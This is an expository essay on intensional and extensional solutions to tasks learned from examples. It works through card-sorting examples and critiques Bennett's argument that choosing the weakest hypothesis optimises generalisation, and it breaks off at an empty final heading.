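# Intensional and extensional solutions to a task: which of the solutions that fit the examples is the intended one

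## Listing the correct answers and stating the rule

People often explain a task by showing a few examples of correct answers, but many solutions fit any such set of examples. At one extreme is a list of the correct answers, and at the other is a rule stating what they have in common. In *Intensional Artificial Intelligence*, Bennett and Maruyama (2021) called the list the extensional solution and the rule the intensional solution, borrowing the terms philosophers use for two kinds of definition. They argued that the most general solution represents the intent behind the task, meaning the quality that whoever set the task wants the outcomes to have. On their account, a learner with that solution knows what the task is for, unlike a mimic, which knows only which answers were accepted before.

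### Extension and intension

In logic, the extension of a term is the collection of things the term applies to. Its intension is roughly its meaning, the condition a thing has to meet for the term to apply. Someone could give the extension of "bachelor" by naming every unmarried man in the world, or its intension by saying "unmarried man". Similarly, one can list the square numbers as 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, or define a square number as an integer multiplied by itself. Nobody can finish the list, but the definition is enough to check that 1,764 is a square, since it is 42 times 42.

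An extension has to be complete. Pointing at a few examples is something weaker, which philosophers call ostensive definition, and it leaves a lot of room for misunderstanding. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Extensions and Intensions*, a blog post about definitions, imagines someone who points at a single tiger and says "tiger". The listener may take the word to mean "dangerous animal" or "yellow thing". (Yudkowsky's post in fact describes pointing as extensional definition, and a commenter underneath put the terminology right.)

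The distinction is much older than its present names. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic*, the Port-Royal Logic used terms that translate as "comprehension" and "denotation", John Stuart Mill used "connotation" and "denotation", and Gottlob Frege used *Sinn* and *Bedeutung*, usually translated as "sense" and "reference". The logician Rudolf Carnap settled on "intension" and "extension" and defined them precisely.

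Carnap represented the different ways things could be with state-descriptions. For each of the simplest sentences in a formal language, such as "Ann is tall" and "Bob is tall", a state-description contains either the sentence or its negation. Two simple sentences therefore give four state-descriptions, one of which matches the actual world. An intension can then be defined as a function from state-descriptions to extensions. If I_P(s) is the set of things that the predicate P applies to in state s, and s* is the actual state, then the extension of P is I_P(s*) and its intension is the whole function I_P. Two predicates P and Q have the same extension if I_P(s*) = I_Q(s*), and the same intension only if I_P(s) = I_Q(s) for every s. "Human" and "featherless biped" have the same extension because they pick out the same beings in the actual world, but their intensions differ because they pick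 out different beings in some possible states. David Lewis later named such functions "Carnapian intensions", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*.

On this picture an intension, together with the facts, fixes an extension, but different intensions can have the same extension. Carnap (1955), in *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages*, illustrated this with an imaginary linguist who studies a German speaker called Karl. By watching Karl and asking him questions, the linguist finds out exactly which things in some region Karl is willing to call *Pferd*. Even if the region is the whole world, more than one property, and possibly infinitely many, will have exactly that extension. So one linguist may write "horse" in the dictionary and another "horse or unicorn". Since there are no unicorns, nothing Karl says about any actual animal can decide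 between them.

Carnap thought the linguist could still decide by asking Karl about merely possible cases, such as whether he would call a thing like a horse with one horn in the middle of its forehead a *Pferd*. As Carnap read him, his opponent W. V. Quine held that the linguist may choose any property that fits the extension, perhaps the simplest one, and that no fact makes the choice right or wrong. For Carnap, each dictionary entry was a hypothesis that Karl's answers could refute. They disagreed about the meanings of words, but someone who has to learn a task from examples is in much the same position as the linguist, and often has nobody to ask about further cases.

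### Three words that look alike

"Intensional" with an *s* is a term about words and sentences, while "intentional" with a *t* is, in philosophy, a term about minds. Intentionality is the power of a mental state to be about something, as a belief about Venus is about Venus. An intention in the everyday sense is different from both, since it is a state of mind with a particular role in bringing about action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* warns against mixing them up, though the words have related histories (medieval logicians used the Latin *intentio* for what philosophers now call a concept or an intension). The similar spelling therefore doesn't establish a link between "intensional solution" and "intent", so when Bennett and Maruyama connect the two, they are making a substantive claim that needs an argument.

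Computer scientists also distinguish intension from extension in programs. Suppose one program adds 5 to a number and doubles the result, while another doubles the number and then adds 10. The programs are extensionally the same because their outputs are equal for every input, but intensionally different because they compute those outputs by different steps. This distinction is finer than Carnap's, since 2(n + 5) and 2n + 10 are equal in every possible state and therefore have the same Carnapian intension. Some logicians want this finer distinction for meaning too. Yiannis Moschovakis, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, identifies the sense of a formula with the algorithm for evaluating it. The encyclopedia gives two formulas that both define the even numbers. One defines "even" and "odd" in terms of each other. The other uses only "even", defining zero as even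 and any other number as even if the number before it is not. On Moschovakis's view, the formulas plausibly have different senses, although they are true of exactly the same numbers.

The computer scientist's distinction applies when two solutions to a task give the same response to every input but reach it by different steps, so no response can reveal the difference. The philosopher's applies when two solutions agree on the examples but give different responses to a new case. Only the second kind of difference affects whether a learner who has seen the examples will get the next case right.

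### Four cards

A small task shows the difficulty. Someone has to sort four cards to the left or right. Each card is red or blue and shows a circle or a square. The setter wants circles on the left and squares on the right, regardless of colour.

A card that has not yet been placed is a *situation*. A card together with a place for it is a *response*, correct or incorrect. The *task* is the set of situations together with the responses that count as correct in them. A *solution* is a statement that, given the situations, picks out exactly the correct responses. *Symbol Emergence and The Solutions to Any Task* (Bennett, 2021) defines tasks and solutions formally, but these informal definitions are enough for four cards. The extensional solution has four entries: red circle left, blue circle left, red square right, blue square right. The intensional solution is "circles left, squares right".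 Both give the same answers for the four cards. They differ only on a card from outside the task, such as a green circle, for which the list has no entry and the rule gives "left".

But the learner receives neither. The setter shows him two correct responses, red circle left and blue square right. These are his *example set*. If he then responds correctly to the cards he has not seen, he has *generalised*.

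Each of the four cards can go two ways, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways to sort them. The two examples fix the places of two cards and leave the other two free, so 4 of the 16 ways fit.

| Sorting | Red circle (shown) | Blue square (shown) | Blue circle (unseen) | Red square (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By shape: circles left, squares right | left | right | left | right |
| By colour: red left, blue right | left | right | right | left |
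| Everything left except the blue square | left | right | left | left |
| Everything right except the red circle | left | right | right | right |

The four sortings match on the cards the learner has seen and cover every possible way of sorting the unseen ones. So he can't tell from the examples alone where the blue circle and the red square go.

Suppose the learner memorises the two examples. His list is correct for those cards but has no entry for the other two. He might add a default, such as "if the card is not on the list, put it on the right". The list and the default together make a general rule, the one in the bottom row of the table, which sorts the red square correctly but the blue circle incorrectly.

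"Sort by shape" and "sort by colour" go equally far beyond the examples, since each places all four cards, but they give opposite answers on the two unseen cards. Given what this setter wants, sorting by shape gets both unseen cards right and sorting by colour gets both wrong. The remaining two sortings get one right each. Someone who picked among the four sortings at random would average one unseen card right out of two, the same as tossing a coin for each card.

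A larger task has the same structure. With n yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ different cards and 2 to the power 2ⁿ ways to sort them, and each new example halves the number of sortings that fit. If the cards vary in size (big or small) as well as colour and shape, there are 8 cards and 256 sortings, and two examples leave 64. For each fitting sorting that puts an unseen card on the left, there is exactly one other that puts it on the right and is the same everywhere else, so it also fits the examples. Half of the fitting sortings therefore put the unseen card on the left and half put it on the right, however many examples the learner has seen. After seven of the eight cards, two sortings still fit, and they differ on the eighth card.

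Riddle (1999), in lecture notes on concept learning, states that a learner who assumes nothing in advance about the target has no rational basis for classifying unseen cases. She notes that a learning procedure called Candidate-Elimination was able to generalise because it implicitly assumed that a conjunction of attribute values, such as "red and circular", could represent the target. If the cards that go left must fit a description of that kind, "everything except the blue square" is ruled out, while "red circles", "red cards" and "circles" remain possible. This reduces the four sortings to three but does not settle the choice between shape and colour.

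In machine learning, a bias is any basis for choosing one generalisation over another apart from consistency with the examples, a definition that Gordon and desJardins quote from Mitchell (1980). The term is neutral. Preferences for short rules, for general rules, or for shapes over colours are all biases. Without some bias, the learner cannot generalise beyond the two cards he has memorised.

Suppose the setter next shows that the red square goes right. That rules out sorting by colour and putting everything left except the blue square. Two of the four sortings remain: "by shape" and "everything right except the red circle". They differ only over the blue circle. Most people would now guess shape, and with this setter they would be right. But someone who wanted the red circle on its own could have shown the same three cards in the same order. Only the last card would settle which sorting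 was intended, and then there would be no cards left to generalise to. In tasks with no last card, the examples never fully settle the rule. Nelson Goodman and Saul Kripke each based a famous philosophical puzzle on rules that agree on every case so far and differ on later ones.

The cards differ from the dispute between Carnap and Quine in that the setter has a definite rule in mind, so the learner can choose a rule that fits the examples and still be wrong. This raises two questions. The first is why he should prefer a general solution to a list. The list makes no mistakes on the examples, and it makes none on the unseen cards because it gives no answer for them, whereas a learner who generalises by colour gets both unseen cards wrong. The second is what makes one general solution the intended one. Generality cannot be the whole answer if it just means how many cards a rule covers, since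 "by shape" and "by colour" each cover all four.

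## How the two kinds of solution are defined

In *Intensional Artificial Intelligence*, Bennett and Maruyama started from the hardware of the agent doing the task. They described the arrangement of its sensors and memory at any moment with a finite number of binary variables, X₁ to Xₙ. They thought continuous quantities unnecessary because no sensor or physical memory has unlimited precision. In a follow-up paper later that year, Bennett kept this framework and defined the two kinds of solution more exactly.

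Sorting the four cards takes three variables. X₁ is the card's colour (1 for red, 0 for blue), X₂ is its shape (1 for circle, 0 for square) and X₃ is its place (1 for left, 0 for right).

### From a situation to a response

A *state* gives each variable a value or leaves it blank. For example, the state with X₁ = 1, X₂ = 1 and X₃ blank describes a red circle whose position is not specified. Setting X₃ = 1 puts the circle on the left. Each variable can be 1, 0 or blank, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 states, including the one in which every variable is blank. Eight of them have no blanks. Z is the set of all states.

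The set G contains the states in Z that satisfy the goal, which are the correct responses. The goal can be anything, and a state may belong to G because it satisfies the goal well enough or with high enough probability. For the setter who wants circles on the left and squares on the right, G has four members, one for each card in its proper place. The set S contains the situations, which here are the four unplaced cards. Every situation must be part of at least one member of G, so each has at least one correct response.

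The learner begins a decision in a situation s. He selects a response r, which here too is a state that includes everything in s and may fill in blanks, and writes it to memory. He succeeds if r is in G. The formalism covers only this decision, not what happens afterwards, although r may itself describe a long plan.

### What makes a statement a solution

The learner needs a statement that is true of the correct responses and false of the others, because the situation alone doesn't determine which way of completing it is correct. Bennett counts a statement as a solution if it is necessary and sufficient to reconstruct G from S. This means that for every situation s in S and every state r that completes s, the statement is true of r exactly when r is in G.

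"Circles left, squares right" meets this condition. Given a red square, the learner can try "left", find that the statement is false, then try "right" and find that it is true. If he does this for all four cards, he recovers all of G. The statement doesn't need to specify which cards exist, because S already does. A list of the four correct responses also meets the condition, and so does a hybrid that lists the two circles separately but has one rule for the squares.

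Both papers use chess to illustrate the range of solutions. One could specify chess by listing every legal game or by writing down the rules. Either would be enough to check whether a given game is legal, though the list is infeasible in practice because there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games by Claude Shannon's conservative estimate. Bennett (2022), in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, treated each game on the list as a rule so specific that it applies only to itself, whereas the rules in a rulebook apply to every game. On this view the list and the rulebook are both sets of rules, and there are many sets between them.

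### The two extremes

One statement is *weaker* than another if it is true of more states. Of the eight states without blanks, "left" is true of four, "circle and left" of two, and "red and circle and left" of one. Joining statements with "and" generally makes a stronger statement, and joining them with "or" makes a weaker one. (Bennett's later papers turn weakness into a number and try to prove that learners should maximise it.)

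The *extensional solution* consists of the strongest, most specific rules that reconstruct G from S. It lists every correct response and joins them with "or":

(red and circle and left) or (blue and circle and left) or (red and square and right) or (blue and square and right)

It is the longest solution possible without redundant parts. For a given task and language there is exactly one such solution.

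An *intensional solution* consists of the weakest, least specific rules that still reconstruct G from S. Its form depends on the language. Bennett describes it for disjunctive normal form, in which conditions joined by "and" make up conjunctions and "or" joins the conjunctions together. An intensional solution is then made of the shortest conjunctions that do the job:

(circle and left) or (square and right)

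Nothing shorter works, because "left" alone is also true of a red square on the left, which is incorrect, and "circle" alone is also true of a circle on the right. Finding such conjunctions is a standard problem in circuit design, and Quine, who opposed Carnap in the dispute over *Pferd*, published a method for it in 1952.

Given S, the list and the rule pick out the same responses, so they must differ in their parts. Bennett proposed to break a statement up at its connectives, measure how weak the pieces are at each stage, and continue until only the simplest conditions remain. He left the exact method to a longer paper. The method matters because comparing only the simplest conditions would not distinguish the list from the rule. Both are built from conditions such as "circle" and "left", each true of half the complete states. They differ in their conjunctions, which is the level that the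 definition in disjunctive normal form uses.

Most of this precision was new in the second paper. Bennett and Maruyama first described the intensional solution as what people would naturally consider the rules of the task, and said these rules tend to consist of the weakest statements that are good enough. They also wrote of it in the singular. The second paper added the disjunctive normal form and stated explicitly that a task may have several intensional solutions. It also replaced the first paper's "perceptual symbol system", an idea from psychology, with a "physically implementable language", meaning any language whose statements can be represented exactly in hardware, such as by an arrangement of transistors. If the language is limited enough to allow only finitely many solutions, a computer can find an intensional one by going through them all. Bennett acknowledged that this moves the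 difficulty into designing the language.

*Philosophical Specification of Empathetic Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Bennett and Maruyama, 2021) applied the same distinction to ethics. It contrasted the "category", a list of every ethical response to every situation, with the "concept", the standard for judging whether a response is ethical.

### Two examples and four intensional solutions

The learner sees only some of the correct responses in G. These form the example set Gₒ, and from them he knows Sₒ, the situations they complete. At least one situation in S has no response in Gₒ. The learner looks for a statement that reconstructs Gₒ from Sₒ. This tests the statement only on the situations in Sₒ, so he is free to choose among statements that differ on other situations.

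Suppose again that the examples are "red circle, left" and "blue square, right". The statement must be true of these two responses and false of "red circle, right" and "blue square, left". It can be true or false of responses to the two unseen cards. No single condition works, since "red" is also true of a red circle on the right and "left" is also true of a blue square on the left. The shortest conjunctions that work are "red and left" and "circle and left" for the red circle, and "blue and right" and "square and right" for the blue square. Choosing one conjunction for each card gives four intensional solutions.

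| Solution to the two examples | Blue circle (unseen) | Red square (unseen) |
|---|---|---|
| Extensional: the two examples as a list | no response | no response |
| Intensional: red and left, or blue and right | right | left |
| Intensional: circle and left, or square and right | left | right |
| Intensional: red and left, or square and right | no response | left or right |
| Intensional: circle and left, or blue and right | left or right | no response |

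There are also four solutions between the extremes, which give one example in full and use a shorter conjunction for the other.

Two of the intensional solutions are the familiar sortings by colour and by shape. The mixtures look odd as sorting rules. Under "red and left, or square and right", for example, a red square can go on either side and a blue circle can't go on either. A learner who knows that every card has a correct place can reject both mixtures. But by definition, a solution to an example set only has to work for the cards in the examples, and the mixtures work for those as well as the sortings do.

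The definition rules out "everything left except the blue square" and "everything right except the red circle" as intensional solutions. Both fit the two examples, but in this language each needs a conjunction of three conditions to express its exception, when two would have been enough for that example. The definition still does not decide between the colour rule and the shape rule, which are equally long and, because each is true of four of the eight complete states, equally weak.

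Bennett accepted that a task can have many intensional solutions, and compared them to the many functions that pass through a given set of points. So two learners who have seen the same examples may settle on different rules. *Compression, The Fermi Paradox and Artificial Super-Intelligence* (2021) argues that agents can communicate only when they construct similar solutions to similar tasks, so learners with different rules may also be unable to communicate.

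The calculation also assumes that the examples include every correct response to the cards they cover. The learner rejects "red circle, right" because he has seen the red circle and the setter did not show it going right. If the setter would accept it on either side, the learner has learned a restriction that the setter did not intend. Bennett and Maruyama state this assumption in their paper on ethics, where the examples contain all the ethical responses to some of the situations. The other two 2021 papers do not state it, although it lets a learner manage without examples of mistakes.

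The situations have to be whole cards. The papers describe S as the states in which a decision takes place, and add that each must be part of some correct response. That condition alone would allow "red", with no shape, to be a situation. But "red square, right" completes "red" and isn't among the examples, so the learner would have to treat it as incorrect and could never learn where the red square goes. The definition works only if a fragment like "red" doesn't count as a state in which a decision takes place.

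### When the examples are sufficient

An example set is *sufficient* if its intensional solutions also solve the whole task. Two examples, a red circle that goes left and a blue square that goes right, are not sufficient for sorting by shape, because only one of their four intensional solutions sorts the remaining cards correctly.

Suppose the setter adds a third card, "red square right". The learner can no longer use "red and left", because it would also allow the red square on the left. "Blue and right" still works for the blue square, but the learner needs "square and right" for the red one, which covers both squares. The only remaining intensional solution is "circle and left, or square and right". It correctly places the blue circle on the left, so the three cards are sufficient.

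Two cards would have been enough if the setter had chosen a red circle that goes left and a red square that goes right. These cards differ only in shape, so the learner has to use shape to tell them apart, and he arrives at the same rule. One card is too few, because if he sees only the red circle go left, the shortest statement that fits is "left", and he will put every card there.

These results depend on leaving out any conjunction the solution doesn't need. After the three cards, "blue and right" is as short as "square and right" and doesn't allow any response that the examples rule out. Adding it with another "or" would give a weaker statement that still fits the examples but allows the blue circle on either side, so the three cards would no longer be sufficient. Bennett's phrase "necessary and sufficient" suggests that such additions don't belong in an intensional solution. But he also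 says that at least one intensional solution uses no more connectives like "or" than it needs, which implies that others may use more.

If an example set is not sufficient, then in Bennett's terms its intensional solutions are solutions to a different task. Someone who sees a red circle go left and a blue square go right, and then sorts by colour, has correctly solved the task of sorting by colour, which the two cards illustrate just as well as the intended task. Bennett gave a larger example in 2022, using chess. Every game an agent wins is a legal game, so a collection of its wins is a subset of the games of chess. But "play chess" and "play chess and win" are different tasks, and the second needs further rules about the goal and how the opponent behaves. Treating a subset of the games as complete therefore specifies a different task. He suggested that people manage to teach each other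 with examples because they take context into account.

Whether an example set is sufficient depends on the task as well as the examples. The same three cards are not sufficient if the setter wanted only the red circle on the left, because the learner will misplace the blue circle. Bennett is right that a learner who always constructs intensional solutions achieves the best possible accuracy when given a sufficient example set, but this follows from the definition of "sufficient". We can't infer from this how often a learner's examples will be sufficient, or whether another way of choosing solutions would do better when they are not.

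### The mimic and the intentional agent

Bennett and Maruyama imagined two agents who are equally good at a task. One understands nothing of its purpose and the other acts with intent. Someone who watched them work could not tell them apart, but someone who watched them learn could, because the mimic needs more examples. The agent that acts with intent can take any proposed response, including one it has never met, and check it against the goal. The second paper turns the contrast into a pair of definitions: a *mimic* always constructs the extensional solution, and an *intentional agent* always constructs an intensional one. (The name "intentional agent" already suggests that an intensional solution is the intent behind the task, which is a further claim.)

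In the card task, the mimic needs all four cards, while the intentional agent needs only two that differ only in shape. The gap grows quickly as tasks get larger. If the cards have ten yes-or-no features and only shape matters, the mimic has to see all 1,024 cards, while the same kind of pair is still enough for the intentional agent.

A similar example, from *Intensional Artificial Intelligence*, is a processor that adds the contents of two registers. If each register holds eight bits, an extensional solution needs 256 × 256 = 65,536 entries for the sums alone, but the same logic of adding and carrying applies to all of them. By the time of the second paper, Bennett had built a program that learned intensional solutions to binary arithmetic and other tasks he called trivial. He described the paper itself as an argument, not experimental proof.

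The first paper claims that, given the same examples, the intentional agent will choose correctly at least as often as the mimic. This depends on the mimic staying silent whenever it has no entry for a card. If the examples are a red circle that goes left and a blue square that goes right, an intentional agent that wrongly settles on colour gets no unseen cards right. It therefore ties with a silent mimic, but on average it does worse than a mimic that tosses a coin for unseen cards. The comparison also treats a wrong response as no worse than no response, which would be a strange assumption in medicine, for example, or for a machine that can ask for help.

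Bennett and Maruyama's example of a mimic was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. When they asked it to solve x + 4 = 10, it correctly answered 6, but for x + 40000 = 100000 it answered 50000. In the paper on ethics, they concluded that such a model had merely memorised a few correct answers. The error shows that GPT-3 had not learned subtraction, but not that it was a mimic in the defined sense, because a list with no entry for the second equation would have given no answer. GPT-3 did answer, but wrongly, much as the learner does when he sorts the unseen cards by colour.

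### When a list is just as good

Bennett and Maruyama noted that the two extremes coincide when the correct responses are scattered completely at random. Because there is no pattern to express as a rule, an intensional solution has to list every correct response, and only the complete set of correct responses is a sufficient example set.

This can happen with only four cards. Suppose the setter wants the red circle and the blue square on the left, and the other two cards on the right. Removing any condition from "red and circle and left" makes it true of an incorrect response: without "red" it allows the blue circle on the left, without "circle" it allows the red square on the left, and without "left" it allows the red circle on the right. The same is true of the other three cards, so the intensional solution is the list. An intentional agent that has seen three of the cards will still generalise,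 and will put the fourth on the wrong side. The responses aren't random, though, and the rule would be very short in a language with a single word for "red circle or blue square". So whether correct responses have a pattern depends partly on the language the learner uses to describe them.

Even when there is a pattern, a list has the advantage of being quick to use, because the learner finds the situation and reads off the response. With a rule, he may have to search for a response that satisfies it, and Bennett and Maruyama conceded that a search through all the possibilities can be unmanageable. In chess, for example, the rules determine the outcome of every endgame under perfect play, but working it out during a game takes time, so programs consult tables that list the result of every position with only a few pieces on the board. Programmers compute these tables from the rules beforehand,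 working backwards from checkmate, and the tables take up more storage than the rules.

Both papers recommend that an agent use the two kinds of solution together, with something close to the list guiding its search for a response that satisfies the rule. Bennett and Maruyama saw a similar division in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. It had the rules of Go, which are an intensional solution to the task of playing legally, and a learned component for judging moves, which they thought was closer to an extensional solution to a different task, choosing the best sequence of moves. They also compared the extensional solution to a polynomial fitted to past observations. But a polynomial has values even at points where nobody has made an observation, and AlphaGo could evaluate positions it had never seen. Both therefore generalise, well or badly, and neither is a list in the sense of the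 definition.

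## Does choosing the least restrictive rule improve generalisation?

Bennett and Maruyama described their two extremes in words. In *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, Bennett compared solutions using a number he called weakness. He argued that a learner who always picks the weakest solution that fits the examples has the best chance of getting new cases right, and does better than a learner who picks the shortest. If that is true, the learner has a reason to prefer a general rule to a list.

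### Weakness as a number

The learner builds statements from a *vocabulary*, a finite set of conditions that are each true or false in any state. In this version, a statement is a set of conditions joined by "and", though a single condition can be complicated, such as "circle and left, or square and right". The *extension* of a statement, written Z, is the set of all statements that include all of its conditions. The statement's *weakness* is |Z|, the number of statements in that set. For the cards, counting only the eight complete states is enough. "Circle and left, or square and right" is true in four of them, so its weakness is 4.

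A task is a *child* of another task, its *parent*, if all its situations and correct responses also belong to the parent. The learner who has seen two cards sorted knows everything about a small child task and wants to solve the parent, which has all four cards. The test for a solution is the one from 2021, now written with extensions. If D is the set of correct responses, a statement m is a solution when

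Z_S ∩ Z_m = D

Here Z_S contains every way of completing the situations in S. A solution to the child generalises if it meets the same condition for the parent. Bennett redefined the intensional solution as the weakest statement that fits and the extensional solution as the strongest, with every other solution between them.

This differs slightly from his original distinction, which depended on the pieces a solution was made of. Weakness depends only on what the whole statement permits, so for the full task of four cards the list and the shape rule are equally weak. They differ in weakness only when some situations lie outside the task, as the two unseen cards do for a learner who has listed two examples.

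The preprint illustrates the scale with strings of four bits, in which the last two bits have to copy the first two. The learner sees 11 completed as 1111 and 01 completed as 0101. Bennett's weakest solution is "the third bit equals the first and the fourth equals the second", which permits four strings. The strongest permits only the two examples. He calls these examples sufficient, which means that every weakest solution to them should also solve the whole task. But the second bit is 1 in both examples, so they don't determine whether the fourth bit copies it or is always 1. The rule "the third bit equals the first and the fourth is 1" fits the examples and also permits four strings, but it wrongly completes 10 as 1011 instead of 1010. The right rule and the wrong one are equally weak, so the learner can't choose between them by weakness, as with shape and colour.

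### The case for short rules

Bennett wanted to replace the much better-known preference for simplicity. People who appeal to Ockham's razor usually mean that one should choose the simpler of two hypotheses that fit the evidence, and computer scientists usually measure simplicity by length. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces it on a given universal computer. A short program can produce a million alternating zeros and ones, but the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the record of the tosses.

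Ray Solomonoff built a theory of prediction on this idea. His ideal learner gives every program that reproduces the data so far a weight of 2⁻ᵇ, where b is the program's length in bits, and predicts the outcome whose programs have the most total weight. A program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. If some program generates the data, the length of that program limits how many wrong predictions the learner makes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, uses the same weighting to choose actions. No computer can run either one exactly, since no procedure finds the shortest program for arbitrary data. Program lengths also depend on the choice of programming language, so the weights do too.

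Minimum description length, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is a related practical method. The usual version minimises the length of the hypothesis plus the length of the data when described with its help. Bennett's candidates all fit the examples exactly, so he counted only the conditions in each statement and called the statement with the fewest the minimum description.

One argument for short rules does not assume that the world is simple. There are fewer than 2,048 rules of at most ten bits. Suppose one of them gives the wrong answer in at least a tenth of cases. The chance that it fits 100 randomly drawn examples is at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, and the chance that any such rule does so is below 6%. So if a ten-bit rule fits all 100 examples, luck is a poor explanation. The argument assumes that new cases come from the same source as the examples, but it assumes nothing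 about which tasks are likely. It also works for any other 2,047 rules fixed in advance, so it depends on the number of rules being small rather than on their length.

Arguments of this kind belong to statistical learning theory. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) uses the theory to justify regularisation, which accepts a slightly worse fit in exchange for a simpler hypothesis. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) considers the alternative of assuming that the world itself is simple. The success of machine learning might be evidence that it is, but an explanation would have to show how the world's simplicity produces that success. The same paper warns against calling some mathematical property of functions "simplicity" and treating that name as a justification. Weakness also needs a justification, and Bennett offered a proof.

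### Three propositions and a formula

Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, argues that choosing the weakest solution is both necessary and sufficient to maximise the probability of generalising from a child task to its parent, and that choosing the shortest is neither.

The proof of the first proposition is a count. Let A be the set of all responses that the parent task might require and that lie outside the situations in the examples. Let B be the part of A that a solution m permits. Bennett counts 2 to the power |A| ways in which the parent could extend the child, one for each subset of A, and says that m generalises to 2 to the power |B| of them. If all tasks are equally likely, then

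p(m solves the parent, given that m solves the child) = 2^|B| / 2^|A|

All the solutions agree on the examples, so a weaker one must permit more responses elsewhere. That makes |B| larger, which raises the probability.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that tasks are uniformly distributed. In the preprint, Bennett justified this assumption on the grounds that a task is arbitrary. Bennett (2025) later defended it in his doctoral thesis, *How to Build Conscious Machines*, arguing that any other distribution would add an unnecessary assumption.

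For the second proposition, he observed that a solution can't generalise unless it permits every correct response to the parent task. It must therefore permit at least as many responses as there are correct ones, and a weaker statement is more likely to do so. This shows only that a solution has to be weak enough. If sorting the four cards by shape has four correct responses, the learner's rule must permit at least four. The shape rule does, but so do the colour rule and any rule that permits five or six. A solution also has to exclude the incorrect responses, and weakness makes that harder.

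### Counting on the cards

The formula is easy to apply to the cards, although this count is not Bennett's. The learner has seen a red circle go left and a blue square go right. Four of the eight states involve the unseen cards: blue circle left, blue circle right, red square left and red square right. Any subset of these four could be the correct responses, so there are 16 possible parent tasks, all equally likely under the assumption of uniformity.

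Three of the solutions that fit the two examples are the list, the shape rule and the permissive rule. The list permits only the examples. The shape rule also permits one place for each unseen card. The permissive rule is the weakest constraint that fits. It forbids only the placements the examples rule out, which are the red circle on the right and the blue square on the left, and permits any placement of the unseen cards.

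| Solution | States permitted | Permitted on unseen cards | Parent tasks it matches exactly | Parent tasks in which it forbids no correct response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | 2 | 0 | 1 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Shape rule | 4 | 2 | 1 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Permissive rule | 6 | 4 | 1 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

By the definition of a solution, each of the three generalises to exactly one parent task, however weak it is. The list is right if no response to the unseen cards is correct, the shape rule if the setter wants shape, and the permissive rule if the setter accepts every placement. The formula gives the figures in the last column, 1/16, 4/16 and 16/16. They are correct if "generalises" means "forbids no correct response", but that is a different and much easier test, which a rule that places no restriction on the unseen cards always passes.

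The 2023 paper also claims that no other way of choosing does at least as well as weakness on every task and better on at least one. This is true in the card example, but it is equally true of always choosing the list, because each solution succeeds on one task where the others fail.

If every card must have exactly one correct place, as the setter in the example intends, only four parent tasks remain. The shape rule matches one of them, while the list and the permissive rule match none. A learner with the permissive rule still has to put the cards somewhere. If he tosses a coin for each, he places both correctly a quarter of the time. The shape rule is right just as often when the four sortings are equally likely. If cards must have at least one correct place but may have two, there are nine possible parent tasks. The shape rule and the permissive rule match one each, and the list matches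 none. So requiring an answer in every situation counts against the list, but it gives no advantage to rules that permit more than one answer.

The vocabulary can also change the result. Suppose the learner has only two conditions, "circle if and only if left" and "red if and only if left". Either one alone fits the examples and permits four states. Both together permit only the two examples, so in this vocabulary the pair amounts to the list. The permissive rule can't be expressed. Choosing the weakest rule now helps, because it leads the learner to a rule that places every card instead of to the list. But so does choosing the shortest, since one condition is shorter than two, and neither preference helps the learner decide between shape and colour.

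Assuming that all tasks are equally likely is therefore less neutral than it looks. "All tasks" could mean the 16 sets of responses, the four sortings or the two rules that a small vocabulary can express, and the solutions fare differently in each case. With either of the first two, the learner can infer nothing about the unseen cards from what he has seen. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* restates a related no-free-lunch theorem about learning in general. For any learning algorithm, there is some distribution of cases on which it will very probably produce a classifier that is often wrong, so no preference among hypotheses, whether for weak ones or for short ones, is safe on every task.

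Bennett also proposed the formula as a replacement for Solomonoff's weights. It would give each statement l in a language L the probability 2^|Z_l| / 2^|L|. These probabilities generally don't sum to one over statements that exclude each other, although he says they do. If the eight card states are the whole language, each has a probability of 2/256, and all eight add up to 1/16. The formula gives the chance that a randomly chosen set of responses contains only responses the statement permits, which is the easier test again.

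### A correction and what it leaves

The AI researcher Nora Belrose noticed a problem with the count, and Bennett credits her in a note to the revised proof in his thesis. He writes there that he had been miscounting tasks and calls the error significant. He had been counting what he now calls *policy tasks*. A solution's policy task is the task whose correct responses are exactly what the solution permits.

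In the revised proof, the parent task the learner wants to solve is either the policy task of some solution to the examples or a child of such a policy task. Bennett then says that a solution that is correct for a task is also correct for its children. The learner should therefore choose the solution whose policy task has the most children. Two tasks count as equivalent if they have the same correct responses, even if their situations differ. The resulting formula is the same as before.

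The step from a task to its children fails in the card example. In the policy task of the permissive rule, the setter accepts the blue circle and the red square on either side. A second setter uses only three of the cards (red circle, blue square and blue circle) and wants the blue circle on the left. All his situations and correct responses also occur in the policy task, so his task is a child of it by the printed definition. But the permissive rule lets the learner put the blue circle on the right, which this setter counts as a mistake.

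One could repair the step by requiring a child task to inherit all of the parent's correct responses in the situations it keeps. The number of parent tasks a solution solves then depends on how many situations it has an answer for. With two unseen cards, a parent task can include neither, either one or both, so the shape rule and the permissive rule each solve four parent tasks. If every situation must have a correct response, the list solves only one, the task with no new cards. The repaired count supports only part of what Bennett wanted. A rule that covers new situations beats a list that doesn't, but once a rule has an answer for every card, making it weaker gains nothing.

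We get the figure of 16 again only if a situation may already contain its response. If the situation is "blue circle on the left", the learner has nothing left to decide, so the permissive rule can't cause a mistake. Treating tasks as equivalent whenever their correct responses match allows such cases to substitute for those where the learner has a real choice.

Another doubt was whether the formalism could handle classification into several classes. Bennett replies, citing a comment by Gabriel Simmons, that one can add to the vocabulary a condition that distinguishes the classes. That seems right, but it doesn't affect how many tasks a solution solves.

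### Can the weakest rule be longer than the shortest?

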